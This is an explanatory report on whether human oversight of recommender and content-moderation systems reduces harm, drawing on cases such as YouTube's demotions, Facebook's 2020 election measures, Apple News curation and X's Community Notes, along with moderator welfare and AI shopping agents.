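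The main problem in Australia's Robodebt scheme was incentives. From 2016 to 2019, the government compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and in theory had the power and understanding to stop a wrong one. But their targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many processed them without proper review.

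These cases show that a company cannot fix the problem by hiring more reviewers if it also rewards them for speed or ignores what they find. The EDPS chose the cases to illustrate how oversight fails, so they cannot be used to estimate how often it fails.

### How a weak check can increase harm

A check that catches some errors can leave people worse off than no check if a company takes more risk because it trusts the check.

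Suppose a service's current ranking leads to 800 views of harmful videos a day. Engineers propose a new ranking that holds attention better but would lead to 2,000. The company will not tolerate more than 1,000, so without reviewers it would reject the change. It then hires reviewers, assumes they will prevent 80% of the harmful views, expects 400 a day and launches the new ranking. If the reviewers actually prevent 30%, users see 1,400 harmful views a day, 600 more than under the old ranking. The reviewers would have to prevent 60% to keep users from being worse off.

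The numbers are invented, and only a company's internal launch documents could show how often it reasons this way. Something similar happened in medicine with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and in a number of cases gave unsafe or incorrect advice. The EDPS says Watson's providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge the system, or didn't understand it well enough.

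Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but leave the reviewer unable to exercise independent judgement. Outsiders often cannot tell when oversight is fictional in this sense. In 2026 TikTok removed a video in which a fact checker gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. It told her employer, the British charity Full Fact, that the video had broken its rules on violent and criminal behaviour, and rejected the charity's appeal. TikTok later reinstated the video and called the removal a moderation error, but Full Fact writes in *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) that it never learned whether a person had looked at the video. TikTok describes its system as "a mix of technology and human moderation",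 which does not tell users whether a person was involved in a particular decision. This is a single case, told by the party that lost the appeal, so it is weak evidence about TikTok's overall accuracy.

The Digital Services Act tries to prevent this by requiring qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints. Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) argues against treating this requirement as a formal duty to have a person review every complaint. An employee who confirms hundreds of rejections a day would satisfy that duty but might change few outcomes. The employee could correct more mistakes by studying which kinds of complaint the software gets wrong and having engineers fix the cause, although people whose complaints nobody read might find that unfair.

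### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up bearing the moral and legal responsibility for a failure that they had little power to prevent. The operator then protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. After workers accidentally cut off the flow of water while clearing a pipe, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps. The clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, but managers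 had chosen to keep the reactor running. Early news coverage nevertheless concentrated on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the designers and managers who had left them with misleading information largely escaped attention.

The public rarely knows who reviews social media posts, and regulators and courts have so far blamed companies for harmful feeds, as in the March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube. This part of the sceptical argument is therefore weaker for recommenders than for cars or power plants, at least with respect to public blame.

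Users may be a better example of a moral crumple zone. A company that offers a screen-time reminder, a "not interested" button and a feed without profiling can suggest that people who keep seeing harmful videos should have used these controls. If the "not interested" button stops working after a while, as the European Commission claims TikTok's does, users are held responsible for feeds they cannot change.

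### Mistakes that compound

Human mistakes can also spread through a recommender, because many systems learn from people's judgements. In *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025) extend the idea of data cascades, described earlier, to the people meant to prevent them. They argue that reviewers who check the quality of data or search results can introduce errors of their own. The resulting recommendations may look appropriate at first, then steadily worsen as the system learns from them. This is a three-page position paper with no experiment of its own, so it does not measure the risk.

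The severity of the risk depends on whether an error grows or fades as engineers retrain the model. Suppose raters wrongly mark a type of video as low quality, and the service shows it 20% less. If the smaller audience leads to another 20% cut each time engineers retrain the model, the videos keep only 33% of their original showings after five cuts (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the decline continues. But if each cut is half the size of the previous one, the videos keep about 66% after five cuts and lose very little more. The two cases look the same after the first cut, but engineers could distinguish them by showing some of the videos at random and measuring how people respond.

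Kennedy and colleagues discuss three settings where they expect human oversight to fail. In education, software that chooses a pupil's next exercise can affect what the pupil masters. Developers rarely monitor the software while pupils are using it, and teachers usually see only dashboards and summary reports afterwards. If the software gives a capable pupil easy exercises for a term, the teacher may see high marks and no reason to intervene. The pupil never attempts the harder exercises that would reveal the mistake.

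Kennedy and colleagues blame poorly resourced oversight for many wrong moderation decisions on social media, especially where systems handle a language or its context badly. They also describe a conflict of interest in online shopping. A reviewer may notice that a recommender favours the platform's own goods over better matches for the customer, but the reviewer works for the platform. The paper cites early evidence that such reviewers are as likely to follow their employer's aims as the principles they are supposed to uphold.

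A teacher could correct the exercises if the software showed which ones it had withheld. Showing more to a shopping platform's employee might not help, because the employee may already have all the necessary information and still have good reason to keep quiet.

### Unequal review

Companies also decide whose posts receive attention. Kennedy and colleagues quote a 2022 report by Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which advises companies, on Meta's effects in Israel and Palestine. BSR found that Meta proactively detected content that might break its rules at significantly higher rates in Arabic than in Hebrew. This was probably because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

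If a company has a classifier for hostile messages in Arabic but not in Hebrew, its own figures can seem to justify the difference. Suppose users post 1,000 hostile messages in each language and other users report 20% of them. If the classifier also finds 80% of the Arabic ones, whether or not anyone has reported them, the company will know of 840 hostile messages in Arabic and 200 in Hebrew. A manager who assigns reviewers according to these totals will put about four times as many on Arabic, and they will find still more. Arabic speakers will lose more posts, including some that the classifier wrongly flagged, while people attacked in Hebrew posts will get less protection.

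BSR's finding concerns software rather than individual reviewers' judgement. It supports a different argument by the sceptics, that people who oversee a system through its own statistics may not see what the system fails to detect. Managers could have found this gap by having people who read each language check random samples of posts.

Human oversight also tends to concentrate on high-value accounts, according to Kennedy and colleagues. Maroussia Lévesque has called this pattern "analog privilege", and Meta's cross-check programme for prominent accounts is an example. Extra care is arguably reasonable for a post that millions of people will see, since a mistake in either direction affects more people. But extra review before removal also gives a harmful post more time to spread, unless the service stops recommending it in the meantime. Choosing posts for extra review by likely audience rather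 than author would give an unknown person's suddenly popular video the same care.

### The harm to reviewers

*Inside content moderation* (2025), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, notes that software handles the easier cases, so people are often left with the most complex and distressing ones. It adds that large platforms often outsource this work to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, where moderators work under precarious conditions.

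Rzeczpospolita's *Moderatorka treści online o ciemnych stronach swojej pracy* (2026) cites an April 2025 Middlesex University study in which more than a quarter of content reviewers said they saw material they found distressing every day, and more than a fifth said every week. Foxglove, a British organisation that supports reviewers' lawsuits, told the newspaper that 144 former Facebook moderators in Kenya were assessed and all were diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to moderators who had developed mental health problems because of the work, according to Gazeta's *A rotina traumatizante dos moderadores de redes sociais*, a republished BBC report. Former moderators told the BBC about trouble sleeping and eating, and one described a colleague who panicked at the sound of a baby crying.

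These accounts leave little doubt that the work has seriously harmed some people, but they do not show what proportion of reviewers become ill, since people involved in lawsuits may have suffered more than their colleagues. Reviewers' mental health is also difficult to measure. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) examines 12 clinical and research measures, including the countries and languages in which researchers have validated them. A questionnaire that works well for patients in the United States may be less reliable for reviewers in Nairobi.

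Working conditions vary too. A former moderator in Morocco told Rzeczpospolita that her company employed four to six psychologists and set aside time each week for a voluntary appointment. Foxglove's spokesman said that outsourced workers usually get no psychological support, only "wellness coaches" who might suggest a walk or some knitting. Reviewers can skip some graphic items, but each skip lowers their accuracy score, which affects their bonus. This penalty may encourage distressed reviewers to guess instead of passing the item to someone else.

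Human review prevents more exposure in total than it causes. In the earlier example, catching 40 popular videos prevented 3.2 million views, or 80,000 for each time a reviewer watched one. But the reviewers' exposure is far more concentrated. Someone who sees ten distressing videos a shift will see 2,200 in a year of 220 shifts. Hiring more reviewers would reduce each person's exposure but expose more people.

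AI reviewers could take over reviewing the worst material if they are accurate enough. The former moderators the BBC interviewed did not call for this, although the interviewer had expected them to, and they expressed great pride in their work. Their pride is a reason to consult them about how the job should change, but it doesn't justify conditions that make people ill.

### How much can a shopper correct?

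AI shopping agents compare products and recommend one, or buy it, on a person's behalf. The buyer may then be the only human who checks the result. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a market with one platform, six sellers and one such agent. The agent scores each product as follows:

perceived value = α × quality − β × price + bias

α and β set how much quality and price matter to the agent. The bias term covers influences that should not matter, such as the product's position in the list, a badge or persuasive wording. The agent is more likely to choose a product with a higher score. The platform decides how much sellers' payments affect the ranking, and the sellers decide how much to pay and how heavily to manipulate their descriptions. Over 20,000 rounds, both sides learn by trial and error what earns them the most, without communicating. The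 buyer's benefit is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

Buyers' average benefit was 0.303 in a fair market, where the platform ranked products by quality and sellers did not manipulate their descriptions. It fell to 0.191, a loss of 37.1%, when the platform and the sellers both adapted to the agent's biases. The loss was 27.0% when only the platform adapted, but buyers gained 9.6% when only the sellers did, because the better sellers had more money to spend on their descriptions and so won more sales.

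Buyers who reject some of the agent's choices can recover part of the loss. If *r* is the share of choices they override and *g* is the proportion of the loss they recover each time, a simple estimate is

remaining loss = 37.1% × (1 − *r* × *g*)

| Choices overridden | Loss if buyers then choose as well as in a fair market (*g* = 1) | Loss if they recover only half (*g* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 37.1% |
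| 10% | 33.4% | 35.2% |
| 20% | 29.7% | 33.4% |
| 50% | 18.6% | 27.8% |

The last column may be more realistic, since a buyer who rejects the agent's choice still has to choose from the list the platform has distorted. Buyers would do better than the table suggests if they could recognise and override the worst choices, but to do that they would have to compare the products themselves, which is the work they gave to the agent. The estimate also assumes that the platform and the sellers do not change their tactics in response.

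In Affonso's model, one rule about how the platform ranks products protects people much better than asking them to check each purchase. When Affonso held the ranking rule fixed, sellers' manipulation slightly helped buyers as long as payments made up no more than about two-thirds of the ranking. When payments alone determined the ranking, manipulation made buyers 69.2% worse off.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how biased the agent is. Affonso made the agent's preference for highly ranked products eight to ten times as strong as ordinary differences in quality and price, based on tests of 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. This position bias alone produced a loss of 29.4%. The agent also never learned from its mistakes, and the simulation had no rival platform. A better agent or more competition would reduce the loss, so the simulation is better evidence about who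 has the power to prevent harm than about how much harm shoppers suffer.

### Whether better design would solve the problem

Many researchers accept that oversight often fails but blame the way organisations set it up. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for doing it better, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The framework defines human oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to choose and train particular people, and counts it as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The least demanding aim is for people to take over when the system reaches its limits. A harder one is to detect its errors, and the hardest is for people and the system together to perform better than either would alone.

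Gaube and colleagues also divide the work between people with different powers. On a video service, a reviewer could stop a single harmful video as it spreads. Engineers could study the reviewers' decisions over several weeks and retrain a classifier that had become less accurate, and compliance staff could make sure the company met its legal duties. This partly answers the complaint that reviewers cannot change the ranking, since they don't need to if somebody who can change it receives their findings and acts on them.

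The EDPS takes four necessary conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. For a video service, these conditions might require the following.

| Condition | What it might require |
|---|---|
| Means to intervene | A control that stops recommendation of a video immediately |
| Access to relevant information | The reason for the flag, the speed at which the audience is growing and a sample of affected feeds |
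| Freedom to override the system | No penalty for disagreeing with the software |
| Intentions that fit the role | Pay that does not depend on viewing time or the number of videos cleared |

Mahlow (2026), in *Factors That Matter*, reviewed research on content moderation and identified 14 factors that influence whether human involvement is meaningful. He also found that researchers do not yet understand well enough what determines the quality of decisions that people and software make together. It is therefore too early to conclude either that a well-designed arrangement will work or that none can.

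The EDPS suggests having two people judge important cases independently. If each catches 80% of harmful videos, and either can stop a video, together they will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If each also wrongly stops 5% of harmless videos, together they will stop nearly 10% of them. The second person adds no protection if both miss the same videos, perhaps because they received the same poor training. Double review also takes twice as many hours, so a company that does not hire more staff will have to halve the time for each decision.

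A company also needs to know whether its reviewers are exercising judgement. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Excellent or useless oversight could produce the same rate. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time. If the officers override the 5% of recommendations that are wrong, every final decision is correct. If they override 5% at random, they correct 0.25% of all cases and introduce errors in 4.75%, which reduces accuracy from 95% to 90.5%.

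Kasneci and Kasneci therefore recommend measuring how many planted errors reviewers detect. Airport security similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans, which also keeps staff alert when real threats are rare. A video service could put 200 videos that experts have already judged harmful into its reviewers' ordinary queue. If reviewers caught 160, the service could estimate their catch rate at 80%, give or take about six percentage points. Such tests would expose reviewers to more distressing material, so the service should use milder examples where it can.

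Sceptics can reasonably object that if supporters blame every failure of human oversight on poor design, no evidence could ever count against oversight itself. Supporters can meet this objection by saying in advance what share of planted errors reviewers must catch, and what the company will do if they fall short. But the company has a reason not to run this test, because a catch rate of, say, 30% might force it to abandon a profitable ranking. Good design therefore depends partly on outsiders who can require such tests and see the results.

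### Three disputed questions of fact

The four views differ partly over values, such as how much lawful speech a service may hold back to protect children, and partly over facts that researchers can investigate.

Supporters of review expect exposure to harmful material to fall when people decide what a service may recommend. Supporters of data curation expect a larger and more lasting fall when people correct the data the system learns from. Those who favour outside accountability expect little improvement unless somebody can compel the company to act. Sceptics expect delays, thin staffing and conflicts of interest to remove much of the benefit.

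People also disagree about how well human overseers judge material, and whether they judge it better than AI reviewers do. This is separate from whether human review reduces exposure, since reviewers who are often wrong could still reduce it by holding back a lot of material. If AI reviewers make fewer mistakes, companies have little reason to make people watch the worst videos, although people would still have to set the standards and hear appeals.

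Changing a feed to lower exposure does not guarantee that people are better off, so regulators still need to know which changes improve users' wellbeing.

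## Does human judgement reduce exposure to harmful material?

A few services have added human judgement to their recommendations, or removed it, on a large enough scale for outsiders to measure what changed. Exposure to misleading material usually fell when people intervened, though often by less than the companies' own figures suggest. It is much harder to show how much of the fall human judgement caused, because the services changed their software at the same time and rarely published a comparison with users who kept the old feed.

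Nearly all this evidence concerns misinformation, because outsiders can collect conspiracy videos and false posts from public pages but cannot see how many dieting videos a particular teenager is shown. The YouTube, Facebook and Apple News cases date from 2019 to 2021, and the services have since changed how they rank content. The research from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about Community Notes, X's system of corrections written by volunteers.

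### YouTube's 70% claim

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples included miracle cures for serious illnesses and claims that the earth is flat. The change applied to less than 1% of the videos on the service and began with a very small set in the United States. The affected videos stayed online and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

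A classifier learned from raters' scores which videos to demote. YouTube reported in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (December 2019) that each video the raters assessed received up to nine opinions, and that doctors advised on videos about medical treatments. The company also said that American viewers spent 70% less time, on average, watching the demoted kind of video through "non-subscribed recommendations".

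YouTube's 70% cut applies only to borderline videos watched through recommendations from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. It leaves out viewing that began with a subscription, a search or a link from another site. If Americans had spent 100 hours on borderline videos, half of them through such recommendations, the cut would reduce those 50 hours to 15 and total viewing by 35%, assuming other viewing stayed the same. YouTube later said that borderline videos got most of their views from other sources, although by then it had been demoting them for some time. A Washington Post report in the South China Morning Post described a 70% cut in all the time Americans spent watching borderline videos, which is a broader claim than YouTube made. The report also said that the company had not released the underlying figures.

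YouTube compared four weeks in September and October 2019 with January 2019. If January was an unusually bad month, some of the decline would have happened anyway. The company had also made more than 30 changes in between, and it did not say how much each contributed.

### What outsiders found on YouTube

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, checked the claim independently. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and recorded the 20 videos YouTube suggested watching next. They kept the 1,000 most recommended videos each day and used their own classifier to estimate how likely each was to promote a conspiracy theory.

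Conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10% of these recommendations in late 2018 and fell briefly to 3% around the start of June 2019, a drop about as large as the one YouTube reported. The researchers also weighted each recommendation by the views of the video it accompanied, because recommendations beside popular videos reach more people. On this measure, the share rose steadily again after May 2019, and by early 2020 it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change.

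Both findings can be true, because YouTube measured watch time and Faddoul and colleagues measured what the system suggested. Viewers may also have followed fewer of the suggestions. But both comparisons start just after a boom in conspiracy videos, so both may overstate what the change achieved.

The recovery was uneven. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 later supplied less than 0.5%. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from less than 0.5% to 25%. Faddoul and colleagues concluded that YouTube was mostly selecting whole channels and that some large ones seemed to be exempt. If so, YouTube could still recommend conspiracy videos from channels it trusted.

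The researchers found few recommended videos on the subjects YouTube had named in its announcement, and none promoting conspiracy theories about the coronavirus, although YouTube hosted many such videos. Videos about political conspiracies such as QAnon were still commonly recommended. This is some of the best evidence that human decisions mattered, since the system seems to have worked well on the subjects staff had chosen to target. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had reported how common each subject was before the change.

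Their method has two other weaknesses. They recorded the suggestions for a viewer with no history, but someone who has watched conspiracy videos for months will probably be offered more of them. Their classifier also relied on words in titles, transcripts and comments. On a test sample, it caught 86% of the conspiracy videos, and 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial. If creators dropped words such as "QAnon" to avoid demotion, the classifier would have missed more of their videos and overstated YouTube's progress.

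By March 2021 YouTube had extended its demotion of borderline videos to every country where it operates. Its goal is to keep views of these videos that come from recommendations of channels the user doesn't subscribe to below 0.5%. On a service with a billion views a day, that would still allow almost 5 million such views daily.

### Whether the videos spread elsewhere

A video that YouTube stops recommending can still reach people through links on other services. In *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020) tested whether sharing of such videos changed when YouTube announced that it would stop recommending potentially harmful ones. They searched for YouTube links in about 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit posts from the four months on either side of the announcement, and used mainstream news videos as a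 comparison group.

After the announcement, links to videos that Faddoul and colleagues had labelled as conspiracies fell by about 0.7% a day. Their average share of all YouTube links was 21% lower after the announcement than before it on Twitter, and 41% lower on Reddit. Links to videos from a set of politically extreme channels also fell, by about 0.3% a day. Buntain and colleagues cite a Queensland University of Technology report in which the same channels' share of recommendations fell from 7.8% in the first half of February 2019 to 0.4% in the second half. YouTube almost certainly caused that drop, because viewers' interests are unlikely to change so abruptly.

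Sharing of mainstream news videos rose over the same period, so the fall in conspiracy links did not simply reflect a general decline in news sharing. But if YouTube recommended mainstream videos in place of conspiracy ones, the change also affected the mainstream videos used for comparison, and the gap between the two groups overstates the fall.

A further difficulty is that the researchers' list of conspiracy videos contained only those that YouTube had recommended often enough for Faddoul and colleagues to record. Once YouTube recommended fewer conspiracy videos, fewer new ones could qualify for the list. Links to the listed videos would then fall as those videos aged, even if people shared as many conspiracy videos as before.

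The results for a broader set of videos make this concern more serious. Buntain and colleagues also tracked everything posted by 80 channels that specialised in conspiracies. Sharing of these videos did not change significantly on Twitter and rose by about 16% on Reddit. The channels may have switched to milder material that escaped demotion, or YouTube may have replaced the demoted videos in its recommendations with the next most similar ones, which could come from the same channels. In either case, viewers might have seen fewer of the videos that raters disliked most but no fewer videos overall from the same channels.

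Users may keep sharing a video after a platform removes it. In May 2020 YouTube deleted *Plandemic*, a film with false claims about vaccines. Twitter users kept posting new copies for the rest of the month, along with links to the film on BitChute, a video site with little moderation. Buntain and colleagues suggest that demoting the film instead might have avoided this reaction, although nobody can test this because YouTube had already deleted it.

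### Facebook's emergency ranking in 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Strongly partisan outlets such as Occupy Democrats and Breitbart became less prominent, according to MakeUseOf. This was over-the-loop oversight, because staff changed what the ranking favoured for all users.

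In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used data from Meta on how often users viewed links to news. They classified more than 1,000 outlets as trustworthy or untrustworthy using published ratings of their factual accuracy. Untrustworthy outlets' share of news views dropped by around 24% during the period from election day to 8 March 2021. A second organisation's ratings gave similar results.

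A comparison over time cannot establish that the changes succeeded, although University College Dublin, where the senior author now works, called them successful. A surge of false claims after the election could have made the effect look smaller, while greater interest in mainstream coverage of the results could have made it look larger. The data also covered only links, classified by outlet, so a true article from an unreliable site counted as untrustworthy and a false claim typed into a post was not counted.

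The case would be much stronger if the untrustworthy share fell when Meta introduced each change and rose when Meta withdrew it. Outsiders cannot check this because Meta has not published the timing or effect of most of the 63 changes. Jackson argues that the public should know more about them (*We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, 2024). The secrecy also caused trouble for other researchers, because the changes overlapped with a large experiment that compared Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one.

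Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, said of the measures that "there has never been a plan to make these permanent." Bagchi and colleagues note that some employees have claimed the company dropped them to protect its growth. YouTube, by contrast, reported that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted tabloid-style videos in 2015. The two services may have differed, but both accounts come from inside the companies, and neither company has released the data.

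### Editors and software at Apple News

Apple News allows a comparison of human and software curation over the same period. In 2019, its app showed two lists of articles on the same screen. Apple's editors chose five Top Stories from 100 to 200 suggestions a day, while software chose the Trending Stories. Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Auditing News Curation Systems*, recorded both lists for 62 days.

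| | Top Stories (editors) | Trending Stories (software) |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,268 | 3,144 |
| Average time on display | 7.2 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Share from the most common source | 9.8% | 16.1% |
| Share from the three most common sources | 23.7% | 45.2% |
| Share from the ten most common sources | 55.7% | 74.8% |

The editors spread their choices more evenly among publishers and used some regional newspapers, which the software never did. Headlines typical of the editors' list were about subjects such as health care, measles and Brexit. The software's list had more headlines about celebrities and more with phrases such as "found dead".

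Bandy and Diakopoulos also checked whether differences between users explained the result. They paid people around the country to send screenshots of the Trending Stories at set times. In the 83 usable screenshots, no article was unique to one user, so the software was not tailoring the list to individuals.

The comparison is better controlled than those for YouTube and Facebook because both lists covered the same news days. But Bandy and Diakopoulos measured variety and subject matter, not harm, and a trivial story, such as one about a celebrity's trial, may not hurt anyone. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said human editors would help the service avoid material meant to enrage people, and the researchers did not measure whether the editors succeeded.

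The two lists also had different purposes, since the software selected stories for popularity and the editors selected those they considered important. Software programmed to limit each publisher to 10% of the list would also have scored well on variety. Editors don't always choose widely, either. Bandy and Diakopoulos cite an earlier study of the British version of Apple News, which found that six publishers supplied 75% of the articles in Top Stories. Editors can also leave out subjects that interest many readers. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the American congresswoman, appeared repeatedly in Trending headlines but never in Top Stories.

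### How Community Notes scores a correction

Community Notes lets volunteers on X write short corrections to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and if its score is high enough, X displays it with the post, which stays up. Readers may then like or repost the post less, which would also make the ranking system less likely to recommend it.

A simple vote would favour whichever political side had more volunteers. Partisanship plays a central role in which posts contributors choose to correct and how they rate one another's notes, according to the review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). *Birdwatch* (2022) describes the system designers' response, which they call a "bridging algorithm" and which gives high scores to notes that people with different views agree on.

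The software predicts each rating as a sum of four parts:

predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The software receives no information about the raters' politics and looks for the values that best reproduce their ratings. If one group tends to like the notes that another group dislikes, the software assigns the groups opposite viewpoints, such as +1 and −1. The last part of the sum then accounts for support that comes from a shared viewpoint, and X uses only the note's helpfulness to decide whether to display it.

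Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. All are equally lenient, and the average rating is 0.5.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Found helpful by the 80 raters | 90% | 70% |
| Found helpful by the 20 raters | 10% | 70% |
| Total "helpful" ratings | 74 | 70 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.4 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0 | 0.2 |

Note A wins a simple vote, but the model attributes its support entirely to viewpoint, with 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for the larger group and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for the smaller one. Note B has the higher helpfulness score because it gets 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 from both groups.

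The score measures agreement between the two main groups of raters, not accuracy. A false note can pass if both groups share a mistake. A correct note can also fail because one group doesn't want to believe it, which is most likely on the subjects where people disagree most.

### What notes do to a post's reach

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best estimate. The researchers followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers combined several posts without a displayed note into an artificial comparison post whose views, likes, replies and reposts had followed the same path until the note appeared. They measured how far the real post fell behind the comparison post over the next 48 hours.

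| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The columns differ because most of the activity came before the note. If *f* is again the share of activity before the intervention, then for reposts 46.1% × (1 − *f*) = 11.6%, so *f* is about 75%. For views, *f* is about 59%. If notes had appeared when each post had only 10% of its eventual reposts, and had still reduced later reposts by 46.1%, they would have prevented about 41% of all reposts.

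Views, the closest measure of exposure, fell least. The average post with a note received 2.73 million views, compared with an estimated 2.89 million without one. Reposts fell much more, so many people evidently read the note and decided not to share the post, while X continued to show it to others. Notes also shortened the person-to-person chains of reposts that are typical of rumours.

These figures apply only to posts that received a note. If one in three misleading posts received a note, and the rest were just as popular, total views of misleading posts would fall by less than 2%.

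The comparison posts are the main weakness. Raters had not found the proposed notes on those posts helpful enough, in some cases perhaps because the posts were true. True and false posts might lose their audiences at different speeds even if they start alike. Slaughter and colleagues tested the method by pretending that each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect during that hour. This makes a large error less likely, but the test covers only one hour.

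In a randomised test by X, people who saw Community Notes on misleading posts were 25–34% less likely to like or repost them. Other estimates vary widely. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes one analysis in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% and a later one by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement. Some of the disagreement may come from when researchers start counting engagement, because including the hours before a note appears makes even a strong effect look small.

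Fact-checking notes seem to have little effect on the accounts that post misleading material. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) also found that these accounts' later posts received fewer replies, mainly in the first week. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) found that notes do not cause the accounts to lose followers. An account that keeps the same followers and habits will probably expose those followers to more misleading posts, each of which needs its own note.

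### Delay and the supply of raters

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that notes reached "helpful" status a median of 6.2 hours after being written. The average was higher, at 21.7 hours, because some notes took days. Volunteers also need time to write the notes. For misleading posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that the first note appeared after a median of 10.4 hours and took another 7.2 hours to receive a verdict. Nearly 88% of the health notes never collected enough ratings for any verdict.

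Late notes are also less likely to succeed. People may lose interest in rating a note once the post is old, so readers may never see a late correction.

Posts that are harder to fact-check are also less likely to have a displayed note. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) asked people how hard 2,250 posts would be to fact-check. Each additional unit of difficulty was associated with 19% lower odds that a post had a displayed note, after adjusting for the post's popularity and the author's following. If volunteers mostly correct the claims that are easiest to disprove, readers get the least help with the claims they would find hardest to check themselves.

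A displayed note may later disappear. When X displays a note, more people see it and rate it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that ratings jumped by 89.5% right after display for notes that later disappeared, but by only 17.3% for notes that stayed. The first raters may have agreed with one another more than the wider public did. X could wait for more ratings before displaying a note, but the post would spread further in the meantime.

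The shortage of raters seems to be growing. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that volunteers submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, while ratings per note fell by 35%, so the total number of ratings hardly changed (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03). Asking for more notes will not help much unless more people also rate them. Reusing notes could save some of the rating work. The same researchers looked for posts on Bluesky, another social network, that repeated claims already corrected on X. An existing note could appear beside such a post without a new round of voting, provided that a person or program correctly recognises the claim.

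### Why there is rarely a control group

Companies routinely test ranking changes on some users before others, so YouTube may well know what happened to people who kept the old recommendations in 2019, but it published only the comparison with January. Outsiders could not create their own control group because they did not know which videos YouTube had demoted or when.

In an emergency, a company also has a reason not to keep a control group. If Meta believed that false claims about the election might lead to violence, it would have had difficulty defending a decision to leave the old ranking in place for a tenth of its users.

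Sharing between users also makes the effect of notes harder to measure. In X's randomised test, when a person saw a note and decided not to repost, their followers became less likely to see the post, including followers who were not meant to see notes. The test can therefore measure how a note affects one person's decision, but not how many views notes prevent across the service. A service could instead introduce notes in randomly chosen countries or regions, since most sharing stays within them.

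Choosing which videos to demote at random would be simpler but could give a very misleading answer. Suppose raters identify 2,000 borderline videos with a total of 2 million views a week, and the service demotes a random 1,000. Weekly views of the demoted videos fall from 1 million to 300,000. The other 1,000 videos fill many of the recommendation slots left empty, and their views rise from 1 million to 1.4 million. The demoted videos then have 79% fewer views than the others, but total views of borderline videos have fallen by only 15%.

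### Separating people from software

Even a good control group would show only the combined effect of YouTube's raters, classifier and demotion rules. The classifier had learned from the raters, so in one sense they deserve credit for everything it did. But a company deciding whether to hire more raters needs to know how much worse the classifier would be without them.

To find out, it would have to run several versions of the ranking at once, each for a randomly chosen group of users. The results might look like this.

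| Version | Harmful videos per 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 20 |
| Classifier trained on labels from a language model | 15 |
| Classifier trained on raters' scores | 11 |
| The same classifier, plus reviewers who check popular videos | 9 |

In this invented example, the full system reduces exposure by 55%. Of the 11 harmful videos it keeps users from seeing, 4 are due to using raters instead of a language model and 2 are due to the reviewers. A company that published only the first and last rows could credit the whole reduction to either people or software.

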